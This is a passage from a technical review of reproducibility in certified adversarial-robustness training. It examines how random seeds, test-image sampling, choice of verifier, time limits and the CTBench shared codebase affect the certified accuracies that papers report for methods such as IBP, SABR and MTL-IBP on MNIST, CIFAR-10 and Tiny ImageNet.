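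| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.05–0.21 | 6 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.09–0.68 | 5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18–0.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.19–0.42 | 5 | 5 |

The claim holds for 15 of the 23 improvements, or half of all 30 cases, and for none of the cases at 8/255. There, only CROWN-IBP's average differs from the published figure by more than three standard deviations, and it is lower.

A gap of three standard deviations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. A t-test that accounts for this, and treats the published figure as one more run of the same method, requires a gap of about five standard deviations for significance at the usual 5% level. Eight of the improvements pass: IBP and CROWN-IBP on Tiny ImageNet and at both MNIST radii, SABR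 on MNIST at 0.1, and MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. Even CROWN-IBP's gain of 2.7 points at 2/255 just misses. Three seeds can't establish that this gain is real, though it probably is, particularly as the published figure may itself be a best run.

### A half-point threshold and lucky configurations

Kaulen and colleagues also trained each of their final configurations with three seeds. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they based their half-point threshold on it.

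One threshold can't suit every setting. Single runs of two identical methods would differ by more than half a point 48% of the time if each method had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but only 8% of the time if each had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On MNIST, where CTBench's standard deviations are mostly about 0.1 points or less, a half-point threshold could lead readers to dismiss a real difference of 0.3 points.

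The threshold is good enough for judging the largest gaps. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues matched eight CTRAIN networks to earlier results, and seven of them have certified accuracies 1.8 to 8.4 points higher. Seeds can't plausibly explain differences of that size. At 8/255, only one of the eight matched networks is more than half a point higher, and two are more than half a point lower.

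Chance also affects which networks reach a Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration once during their search, because repeating every trial would have taken too much computation. Suppose two configurations have the same natural accuracy, and their certified accuracies would average 64.0% and 63.7% over many runs. If their single runs give 63.8% and 64.3%, the worse configuration takes the better one's place on the front.

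Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that "lucky" configurations can enter in this way. When they replaced the single runs with three-seed averages, some configurations beat others on both accuracies, so the points no longer formed a Pareto front. They argue that this doesn't undermine their results, partly because they evaluated the networks on images not used in training. But they also used those images for tuning, so evaluating on them doesn't protect against lucky runs.

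### Ten ordinary networks with very different robustness

Seeds had a much larger effect in Le and Cao's *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per image.

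On MNIST at a radius of 0.007, the networks certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao compared this variation with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Müller and colleagues. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

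The 28.9-point figure doesn't apply to certified training. The ten networks had ordinary training, which doesn't make proofs easier, and Le and Cao tested them at radii where proofs were beginning to fail. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a seed that shifts the radius at which this drop occurs by 0.001 can change the result by about 30 points. Certified training on MNIST uses radii of 0.1 and 0.3, which are 14 and 43 times as large as 0.007, and CTBench's standard deviations at those radii are at most 0.21 points.

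Le and Cao also emphasise that natural accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. This is partly because they stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%.

Their call for confidence intervals applies to certified training. At 8/255, five of CTBench's six averages lie within 0.43 points of each other, so a table without intervals would suggest a ranking that the runs don't support.

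### What 10,000 test images can settle

A confidence interval also has to account for the choice of test images. If a network's certified accuracy over all possible images from the same source is p, its measured certified accuracy on a sample of n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 63% certified accuracy on 10,000 images, this is √(0.63 × 0.37/10,000), or 0.48 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 64%, even though the network is fixed and each proof is certain.

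With only 50 images, the standard error at this accuracy is about 7 points, which helps explain another of Le and Cao's findings. They split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 at one radius on the Mars images, which they took as evidence that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. At that radius, the networks' results had a standard deviation of only 5.9 points over all 100 images, so sampling error alone could have hidden real differences between them.

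Sampling error from the choice of test images can't explain why two groups get different results for the same method, because they test on the same images, but it does affect the claim that one method is better than another. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) divides the variance of a result into a part due to the seed and a part due to the test images. More training runs average out the first part, and a larger test set reduces the second. If every run uses the same test set, more runs can't show whether a method merely happens to suit those images.

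Using the same images does help when comparing two networks. Most images are easy for both or hard for both, so they cancel out, and only the images on which the networks disagree affect the difference in certified accuracy. If the first network certifies b images that the second doesn't, and the second certifies c images that the first doesn't, the difference is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of test images. Its standard error is about √(b + c)/n when b and c are similar.

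CTBench's data show how much it helps to compare networks on the same test images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks certified each image. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified 9,180 images and none certified 452, so any two networks could disagree only on the other 368. The full counts imply that an average pair disagrees on about 163 images, which makes the standard error of the difference in their certified accuracy about 0.13 points. If each network were tested on its own 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.34 points, and reducing it to 0.13 would take about seven times as many images.

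At 8/255, pairing helps less, because the results of two networks differ on about 1,120 images on average. The standard error of the difference is 0.33 points, compared with 0.67 for separate test sets. MTL-IBP's published lead over SABR at this radius is 0.31 points, or 31 images, so even a paired comparison probably couldn't show that MTL-IBP's network would stay ahead on new images. The paired test requires the result for each image, so published accuracies alone aren't enough to run it. Mao and colleagues released their trained networks, so others can produce these results without retraining.

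A paired test compares two trained networks, so comparing the methods that produced them still requires several seeds. In CTBench's averages at 8/255, MTL-IBP leads SABR by 0.26 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.37 points calculated from the spread between seeds. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.7 points with a standard error of 0.45, so three seeds are plenty.

Showing that two methods are equally good takes more runs than researchers usually perform. Knopov and Shvai give an example that uses a different measure of accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two runs per method, the chance of confirming that two methods were within 0.01 of each other was only 3%. Raising that chance to 80% required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

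Detecting a small difference also takes many runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points, which is typical at 8/255, detecting a true difference of 0.3 points with 80% probability takes about 17 runs per method. At the speeds Mao and colleagues report, training and certifying 17 SABR networks would take one GPU about three weeks.

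## Verifier comparisons: one trained network, several certified accuracies

A network's certified accuracy can change without retraining because it depends on which proofs a verifier finds within its time limit. For their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 0.62% of the test images with interval bounds, 23.31% with CROWN-IBP bounds, and 64.41% with the complete verifier MN-BaB.

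### Branch and bound, step by step

A ReLU neuron is stable if it is always active or always inactive within the box. An unstable neuron is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others, so a verifier has to approximate it. MN-BaB and the other complete verifiers in this field use branch and bound to remove these approximations one neuron at a time.

Suppose a network has one input x in [−1, 1] and the margin

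0.2 + ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The true margin is never below 0.2. The verifier starts by bounding it over the whole box. The two neurons lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, which is too loose to show that the margin is always positive.

The verifier then splits the first neuron into its two cases and bounds the margin again in each. If the neuron is inactive, x is at most 0, both neurons output 0, and the margin is 0.2, which completes the proof for that case. If the neuron is active, x lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron is still unstable, and the interval bound is still −0.8, so the verifier splits the second neuron too. When x is between 0 and 0.5, the margin is 0.2 + x. When x is between 0.5 and 1, it is 0.2 + x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.2 − x. Neither falls below 0.2, so the verifier certifies the image.

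The search can also reach the time limit without a result, or find a counterexample. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the margin would be −0.1 for every x below 0, and any of those points would disprove robustness.

The order of the splits affects the running time. Splitting the second neuron first would have finished the example in two cases instead of three. If that neuron is inactive, nothing is subtracted and the margin is at least 0.2. If it is active, x is at least 0.5, so the first neuron must be active too. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so even if only 1% are unstable, the verifier has about 2,300 neurons to choose from.

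Verifiers differ in how they choose which neurons to split and how they compute bounds. MN-BaB uses bounds that treat several neurons jointly. OVAL comes from De Palma's group. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN's straight-line bounds. It improves these bounds by gradient ascent and feeds each split back into the calculation, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won that year's edition of the annual competition, in which verifiers attempt the same set of problems.

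### Six fixed networks under three verifiers

Mao and colleagues ran the same comparison on all six of their networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All figures in the table are percentages. Adversarial accuracy is the most that any verifier could correctly certify.

| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.97 to 1.26 |
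| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 1.16 to 1.69 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 1.00 to 1.68 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.37 to 2.82 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 1.32 to 2.64 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 1.53 to 3.42 |

Interval bounds rank the six methods in the reverse order of MN-BaB. A group that had only enough compute for interval bounds would conclude that plain IBP is the best method and MTL-IBP the worst.

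Results for the newer methods depend more on the verifier because these methods train less strongly for tight interval bounds. IBP training makes the bounds nearly exact. CTBench's MTL-IBP and SABR networks for this radius use very small values of α and λ, which constrain the networks less, so they can classify better, but their interval bounds over the full box remain loose.

The last column of the table shows the same effect inside the networks. Its lower figure is the share of neurons that switched when Mao and colleagues tried 50 random perturbations of an image, and its upper figure is the share that interval bounds could not prove stable. The two figures are close for the IBP network, but in the MTL-IBP network more than half of the neurons not proved stable never switched in the samples. Tighter bounds may prove many of these stable, which would leave fewer neurons to split.

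Certified accuracy depends less on the verifier when networks are trained for a larger radius, because good results at larger radii require much stronger IBP regularisation. In De Palma and colleagues' results for MTL-IBP, replacing CROWN with a complete verifier raised certified accuracy by 11.9 points at 2/255 but by only 0.8 points at 8/255.

### Cheap verification as a stand-in

Kaulen and colleagues used incomplete verifiers to choose networks during their search, then ran α,β-CROWN on the selected networks. To test whether the incomplete verifiers' results were a good guide to the complete ones, they calculated Spearman rank correlations between certified accuracy under CROWN and under complete verification. A correlation of 1 means both verifiers rank the networks identically, and −1 means the orders are reversed. The number of networks is in parentheses.

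| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.74 (11) | 0.85 (10) | 0.67 (11) | 0.33 (10) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.00 (13) | 1.00 (8) | 0.84 (12) | 0.98 (12) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.62 (9) | 0.70 (5) | 0.39 (7) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues consider high. The correlations are strong at 8/255, but much of the other evidence is weak. With ten networks, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 is compatible with no relationship. None of the four Tiny ImageNet correlations is significant either. The perfect correlation for MTL-IBP there comes from two networks, which would be in the same order half the time by chance.

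Kaulen and colleagues also ran the complete verifier only on networks that did well under faster verification, so the test can't reveal a network with low certified accuracy under CROWN but high certified accuracy under α,β-CROWN. On the other hand, networks on a Pareto front tend to be close competitors, which are harder to rank than a random selection.

Each of these correlations compares networks trained with the same method. Across the six methods in CTBench, the correlation with MN-BaB is −1 for interval bounds and −0.94 for CROWN-IBP bounds. A verifier that needs little compute can therefore help tune one method but be badly misleading about which method is best.

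### Do complete verifiers agree?

Complete verifiers agree much more closely. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL on CIFAR-10 and found that only one of the two certified 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. They don't name the network, but the counts fit only their MTL-IBP networks. If they used those networks, adding OVAL's proofs to MN-BaB's would raise certified accuracy from 64.41% to 64.51% at 2/255 and from 35.41% to 35.46% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues decided the gain was too small to justify the extra computation.

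Despite this agreement, both verifiers may have missed proofs for the same images, because they work on similar principles. At 2/255, there were 3,549 images that neither verifier certified. Of these, 3,231 were misclassified or had a known counterexample, which leaves about 318 undecided.

Verifiers differ much more on images chosen to be hard. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. Those attempts would have used about 830 hours of computation without producing a result.

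Kaulen then selected ten images per network based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, including three on which it had timed out and three that had taken it between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With a competition time limit averaging six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 27 of the 60 cases, Vibecheck in 22, NeuralSAT in 16 and PyRAT in 6. These gaps are weak evidence about a full test set, where hard images are much rarer. The selection also guaranteed that α,β-CROWN could solve 42 of the 60 problems with enough time.

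The number of images that time out varies greatly between networks, which can distort comparisons of network designs. At 2/255, the standard CNN7 in this set had 66.04% certified accuracy with 6.58% of images timing out, while a wider version had 60.28% with 14.33% timing out. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

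### Time limits and hardware

Kaulen and colleagues tested how much the time limit matters by repeating their analysis with shorter limits. On CIFAR-10, 100 seconds per image recovered most of the networks on the Pareto fronts found with 1,000 seconds. At 2/255, this cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of 6 to 7. Tiny ImageNet needed 250 seconds per image, which cut the time by half for SABR and by slightly less for MTL-IBP.

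A shorter limit saves so much time because failed attempts take up most of it. For the competition's standard CNN7 at 2/255, the 658 images that timed out would take 183 hours at 1,000 seconds each, but 18 hours at 100 seconds each.

Certified accuracy still rises with a longer time limit, but by similar amounts for the networks being compared, so the fronts move but keep roughly the same shape. A limit of 100 seconds is therefore adequate for choosing between networks if they all get the same limit. Comparing the resulting accuracies with another paper's results at 1,000 seconds would be unfair, and Kaulen and colleagues recommend long limits for published figures. Their own MNIST results used a 300-second limit, and they think 1,000 seconds would have raised the accuracies.

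Equal time limits also allow different amounts of computation on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on much faster GPUs than Mao and colleagues used for MN-BaB. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers try to limit this problem by running every verifier on machines of equal cost. Each team still chooses between machines with a GPU and a machine with more processor cores. For certified training, hardware speed probably matters little, since a tenfold change in the time limit barely altered the CIFAR-10 fronts.

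The verifier's settings also matter. Kaulen and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN needs careful tuning to give its best results, but they kept its standard configuration to avoid favouring any training method. They did adjust the number of subproblems it processed at once to fit the GPU's memory, using 1,024 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

All these comparisons assume that the proofs are correct, but rounding can introduce errors into a verifier's arithmetic. For example, a verifier might calculate a margin of +0.000001 when the true value is −0.000001. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for inputs that exploit rounding and found some that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness.

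Even if a verifier's arithmetic is perfect, its proof may not hold for the network that people run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers bound an idealised network with full-precision arithmetic. The network in use is subject to the same rounding effects that make training hard to repeat.

Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could receive credit. Because of this, Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the conditions exactly, and they run the network on a fixed software version to check its output. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts against another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still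 come out differently on another system. Hardware can also affect a verifier's guarantees. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors for runs on a CPU, but they entered the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU.

Ordinary programming mistakes may be a greater danger than rounding. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how, in the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one set, but these later turned out to be unreliable because of a fault in how it used an external solver. No competitor had found a counterexample to any of those problems, so nothing in the results contradicted the proofs. *SoundnessBench* addresses this by training 26 networks with hidden counterexamples, so any proof claimed for an input that has one must be false.

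Error rates vary widely between verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 neural network problems with known answers and found that 3% of their verdicts were wrong. That rate doesn't carry over to certified training, which uses specialised verifiers. Many of the errors were false alarms, which would lower certified accuracy. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded one incorrect result and 3,164 solved problems for α,β-CROWN. They can catch a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample, so the true number of incorrect results could be higher.

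Rounding is unlikely to matter much for the networks discussed here, because it can produce a false proof only if the calculated bound is barely above zero. The comparison of MN-BaB and OVAL also limits any error that affects only one of them to 0.15 points at 2/255, although it would not reveal an error they share.

### How much of the published gaps comes from the verifier

Switching from incomplete to complete verification raises certified accuracy enough to explain some of the disagreements between papers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench's certified accuracies for IBP and CROWN-IBP are both 3.14 points above the published ones. The published figures come from incomplete verifiers, so the fairest comparison applies the same type of bounds to CTBench's networks.

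| Method | Published | CTBench, same type of bounds | CTBench, MN-BaB | Share of gain due to verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 56% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 72% |

More than half of each improvement therefore comes from more thorough verification, although Mao and colleagues present their results as evidence for better code and tuning. If a complete verifier had added as much to the original CROWN-IBP network as it did to CTBench's, SABR's published lead over CROWN-IBP would also shrink, from 8.9 points to 6.6, almost the same as in CTBench.

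Differences between complete verifiers matter mainly when methods are nearly tied, as most of them are at 8/255. For the five closest methods in CTBench, 0.2% to 0.8% of images are neither certified nor successfully attacked, so a better verifier could change their order. At 2/255, a better verifier could also change the order of MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR.

Differences between verifiers cannot fully explain the widest gaps. CTBench's SABR network for Tiny ImageNet has an adversarial accuracy of 21.16%, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most that share of images. Both SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues matched to earlier results exceed 27% certified accuracy, so at least 6 points of the difference must come from training.

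## CTBench: one codebase and a common tuning procedure

Code, settings, random seeds and verifiers can each change a method's reported accuracy, so a fair comparison has to control all of them. Before CTBench, researchers had a shared library for computing bounds and a benchmark from 2023, but neither came with a common way to train and tune.

### Shared resources before CTBench

The library is auto_LiRPA, which Xu and colleagues released with their 2020 paper on loss fusion. A user supplies a network and a range of inputs, and the library computes bounds on the outputs with IBP, CROWN-IBP, CROWN or α-CROWN, which adjusts CROWN's straight lines to tighten the bounds. Groups that use the library don't have to write their own bound calculations, which removes one source of disagreement between their results.

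The library also includes training scripts and trained networks as starting points, but they don't set a standard procedure. In auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, the MNIST script trains a small residual network, the CIFAR-10 command trains a different design in batches of 256 images, and the Tiny ImageNet command trains a third in batches of 100. The developers suggest a smaller batch for a single GPU. Two groups could therefore use the same bound calculations and still differ in network, schedule, tuning and verification.

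Li, Xie and Li published the first benchmark for certified robustness, *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). It covers verifiers as well as training methods, including randomised ones, whose guarantees hold only with high probability. Mao and colleagues call it outdated because its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while recent methods exceed 93% and 62%. Age explains only part of the gap, because Gowal and colleagues had already certified 91.8% on MNIST in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues 54.0% on CIFAR-10 in 2019. A benchmark whose best results are below published ones can't show which method is best when each is trained well.

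### One procedure for six methods

CTBench writes the training loss of every method in the same form:

L = κ · L_nat + (1 − κ) · L_rob + L_reg

Here L_nat is the ordinary loss on unmodified images, L_rob is the method's own robust loss, and L_reg contains the ℓ1 penalty and the two penalties from Shi and colleagues. Mao and colleagues explain in the notes to their repository that each method inherits from a base class and replaces only the steps that differ. For example, SABR's class changes the input box, and TAPS's changes how bounds pass through the network. All methods therefore share the code for loading images, normalising batches and updating weights.

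All six certified-training methods use CNN7, IBP initialisation and one fixed seed. The schedule depends on the benchmark but not on the method. On MNIST, every network trains for 70 epochs in batches of 256 images, ε rises over the first 20 epochs, and the learning rate falls at epochs 50 and 60. The remaining settings come from a search over these values:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 × 10⁻⁶, and also 3 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
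| κ | 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Training radius | 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times the test radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255; fixed elsewhere |
| λ (SABR, STAPS) | Mostly the published value, raised in steps of 0.1 if the network is hard to certify |
| α (MTL-IBP) | 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 at the three smaller radii; 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Weight of the attack's gradient (TAPS, STAPS) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 |

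The table gives 7 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 252 combinations for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At the speeds Mao and colleagues report, training and certifying one network takes about 3.5 days on one GPU, so trying every combination would take almost two and a half years. They instead narrowed the search "based on human knowledge", and they don't list how many configurations they tried for each method.

The published list also omits the ℓ1 penalty of zero that all six methods ended up with at 8/255, and the gradient weight of 5 that TAPS and STAPS ended up with at 2/255. Each released network comes with a file of its exact settings, which anyone repeating a run can use instead.

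In the 2025 paper, CTBench tried to verify images with interval bounds first, then CROWN-IBP bounds, and ran MN-BaB only on the images that remained, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Mao and colleagues have since made α,β-CROWN the default verifier and moved MN-BaB to a folder for older code. They also offer a newer software environment, which they say is "not expected to exactly reproduce the original paper numbers", although their test runs gave comparable results.

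The definition of adversarial accuracy has changed too. The paper counted counterexamples found by branch and bound as successful attacks, but the new summary lists them separately, so the same network can now receive a higher adversarial accuracy. Because the repository has no numbered releases, a paper that uses CTBench has to state which version of the code and which verifier it used, or its results may not be comparable with the 2025 figures.

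### How the lead over IBP changed

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified accuracy is 93.10%, so its certified error is 6.90%. In relative terms, that is 8.15% higher than the 6.38% published for the best later methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP. In CTBench, IBP's error is 6.20%, only 2.48% higher than the 6.05% of the best method, TAPS. In absolute terms, the gap shrank from 52 images in 10,000 to 15.

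Mao and colleagues describe these percentages as reductions in error, but reductions calculated relative to IBP's larger error would be 7.54% and 2.42%. The next table uses their formula for all five settings.

| Setting | IBP's extra error, published | IBP's extra error, CTBench | Best method's lead, published (points) | Best method's lead, CTBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 27.3% | 17.6% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
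| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.15% | 2.48% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 28.3% | 23.7% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 11.1% | 10.9% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank in every setting, but by very different amounts. It fell by about 70% at the two large radii, where it was already small, by a fifth on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and hardly at all on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's advantage in natural accuracy grew from 4.4 points in the published results to 5.8 in CTBench. The finding that newer methods lose much of their advantage under fair conditions therefore applies mainly to certified accuracy at large radii.

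CTBench changed the ranking of methods on Tiny ImageNet. CROWN-IBP, an older method, certifies 22.14% of images, ahead of the newer SABR (20.96%) and TAPS (21.58%). In the published results, it trailed both by more than two points. Of the newer methods, only MTL-IBP, at 27.73%, keeps a clear lead over CROWN-IBP.

MTL-IBP's 6.8-point lead over SABR in certified accuracy in CTBench probably reflects poor tuning of SABR. De Palma retrained both methods in his own code for *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), and they performed about equally well on Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over four runs, SABR reached 41.13% natural and 26.46% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 41.20% and 26.37%. SABR also did far better in CTRAIN than in CTBench.

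CTBench's search rule may explain why it missed these better SABR networks. The rule starts from the published λ and only allows increases, which strengthen the IBP regularisation. But the adversarial accuracy of CTBench's SABR network is already only 0.2 points above its certified accuracy, compared with a gap of 3.3 points in De Palma's SABR networks. Almost every image that resists attack in CTBench's network is therefore also certified, which suggests that the regularisation was too strong and that λ should have been reduced.

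Four certified accuracies are below the published figures: CROWN-IBP's at 8/255, TAPS's at 2/255 (by 0.3 points), and two of MTL-IBP's (by 0.03 points or less). Natural accuracy is lower than published in 14 of the 30 cases, including five of the six methods at 2/255.

On a poster about CTBench, Mao and colleagues describe the improvements as comparable to algorithmic advances "with only implementation changes". This overstates the role of the code, since new settings and more thorough verification also contributed.

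### Limits of the tuning procedure

CTBench chooses settings by certified accuracy, so it may pass over a network with slightly lower certified accuracy but much higher natural accuracy. Mao and colleagues reply that earlier work had the same goal, and they add curves showing how the two accuracies change as λ or α varies. The curves cover SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but they don't show what IBP or CROWN-IBP could achieve at a higher natural accuracy.

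The search ranges also favour some methods and settings over others. MTL-IBP and TAPS have an extra setting to tune that IBP lacks, which gives them more chances of a good result. The training radius varies on only one of the five benchmarks. Some ranges are probably too narrow. In six of the seven cases where the selected κ was above 0, it was 0.3, the largest value available, so a larger value might have done better. On Tiny ImageNet, the selected α for MTL-IBP is also at the top of its range.

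The same images are also used for tuning and for the final results. Mao and colleagues follow common practice in training on the training set and certifying on what they call the validation set, which for MNIST and CIFAR-10 is the standard test set. They used those images to set the ℓ1 penalty too. Settings chosen this way may suit those particular images.

The size of this effect can be estimated roughly. At 8/255, the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 0.33 points from the choice of test images. Suppose a method has 24 equally good configurations, the number that IBP's ℓ1 and κ values allow, and their results vary independently, with that standard error for the difference between any two. The best would then score about 0.45 points higher on the tuning images than on new ones. The real effect is probably smaller, because similar configurations tend to certify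 the same images. All six methods benefit, so the inflation partly cancels when comparing them, but at 8/255 the best method's lead over IBP is only 0.13 points.

CTBench also covers only ℓ∞ perturbations. It excludes, for example, ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Mao and colleagues argue that no deterministic training method for other norms scales to large networks. They cite an ℓ2 verifier tested on networks with 192 hidden neurons, while CNN7 has over ten million weights. Bound propagation works poorly for ℓ2 because it would have to enclose the allowed inputs in a box. For an ℓ2 radius of 1, which is typical in randomised methods, that box would allow every pixel any value from 0 to 1, so the bounds would be useless.

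This reply applies to ReLU networks trained with bound propagation, but not to networks whose design limits how quickly their outputs can change. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, such designs are very effective for ℓ2 perturbations. One of them, SortNet, also has a published certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, five points above the best network in CTBench. CTBench omits SortNet because it includes only methods built on IBP. Mao and colleagues justify this restriction by saying that the alternatives perform worse, which isn't true at this radius.

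### Can a shared codebase spread mistakes?

A bug in shared code affects everyone who uses it, and comparing methods within the library may not reveal it. If the bug lowers every method's accuracy equally, the ranking doesn't change. But a bug in the PGD code would harm SABR and MTL-IBP but not IBP, and the resulting gap could look like a weakness of the newer methods.

A fault in verification can produce false proofs, whereas one that affects only training can do no more than make the network worse. In CTBench, a single fault could affect both steps, because interval bounds are used both to train networks and to certify the easiest images. If both steps ran the same faulty code and it made the intervals too narrow, training could fit the network to the error, and the first verification step would then wrongly certify images. Attacking the certified images as well as the uncertified ones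 could catch some of these false proofs. Mao and colleagues provide automatic tests of the code but describe them as incomplete.

CTBench's change of verifier makes its results easier to compare with CTRAIN's, but it also makes the two libraries less independent. CTRAIN already relied on auto_LiRPA, and RWTH Aachen University ties CTRAIN's development setup to one version of it. CTBench now relies on auto_LiRPA too, because α,β-CROWN uses it to compute bounds. MN-BaB is still available in CTBench, so researchers can look for errors by checking a sample of networks with both verifiers.

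Poor settings can spread in the same way as code faults, and they may matter more. A researcher who takes SABR's Tiny ImageNet settings from CTBench gets a weak baseline even if the code is correct.

### Retraining and quoting in later papers

Researchers have only partly adopted shared libraries. De Palma cites CTBench in his 2026 paper but retrained the main baselines in his own code, which uses auto_LiRPA for bounds. He ran each method four or six times, reported confidence intervals, and verified the networks with OVAL for up to 600 seconds per image. He also used published results for a wider comparison. Kaulen and colleagues likewise combined retraining in CTRAIN with published results.

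*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from a group at Queen's University Belfast, builds on CTBench. It introduces AD-CERT, which resembles MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss with one that trains the network to give the same output on an attacked image as a second network, the teacher, gives on the original image. The teacher is adversarially trained, and for most benchmarks the group used networks that Mao and colleagues had released.

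The main table in the AD-CERT paper still quotes baseline results from CTBench instead of retraining the baselines. The researchers call this a fair comparison because AD-CERT uses the same library, but the quoted networks were verified with MN-BaB and the AD-CERT networks with α,β-CROWN. On MNIST, AD-CERT leads the best quoted result by one image in 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.3, so even a small difference between verifiers could reverse the order.

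They also reimplemented one competitor, De Palma's CC-Dist, in CTBench. CC-Dist uses a teacher too, but trains the network to match the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs. The table gives natural and certified accuracy.

| Setting | CC-Dist, published | CC-Dist, rebuilt in CTBench | AD-CERT, same setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 79.21 / 65.20 |
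| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 53.49 / 35.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

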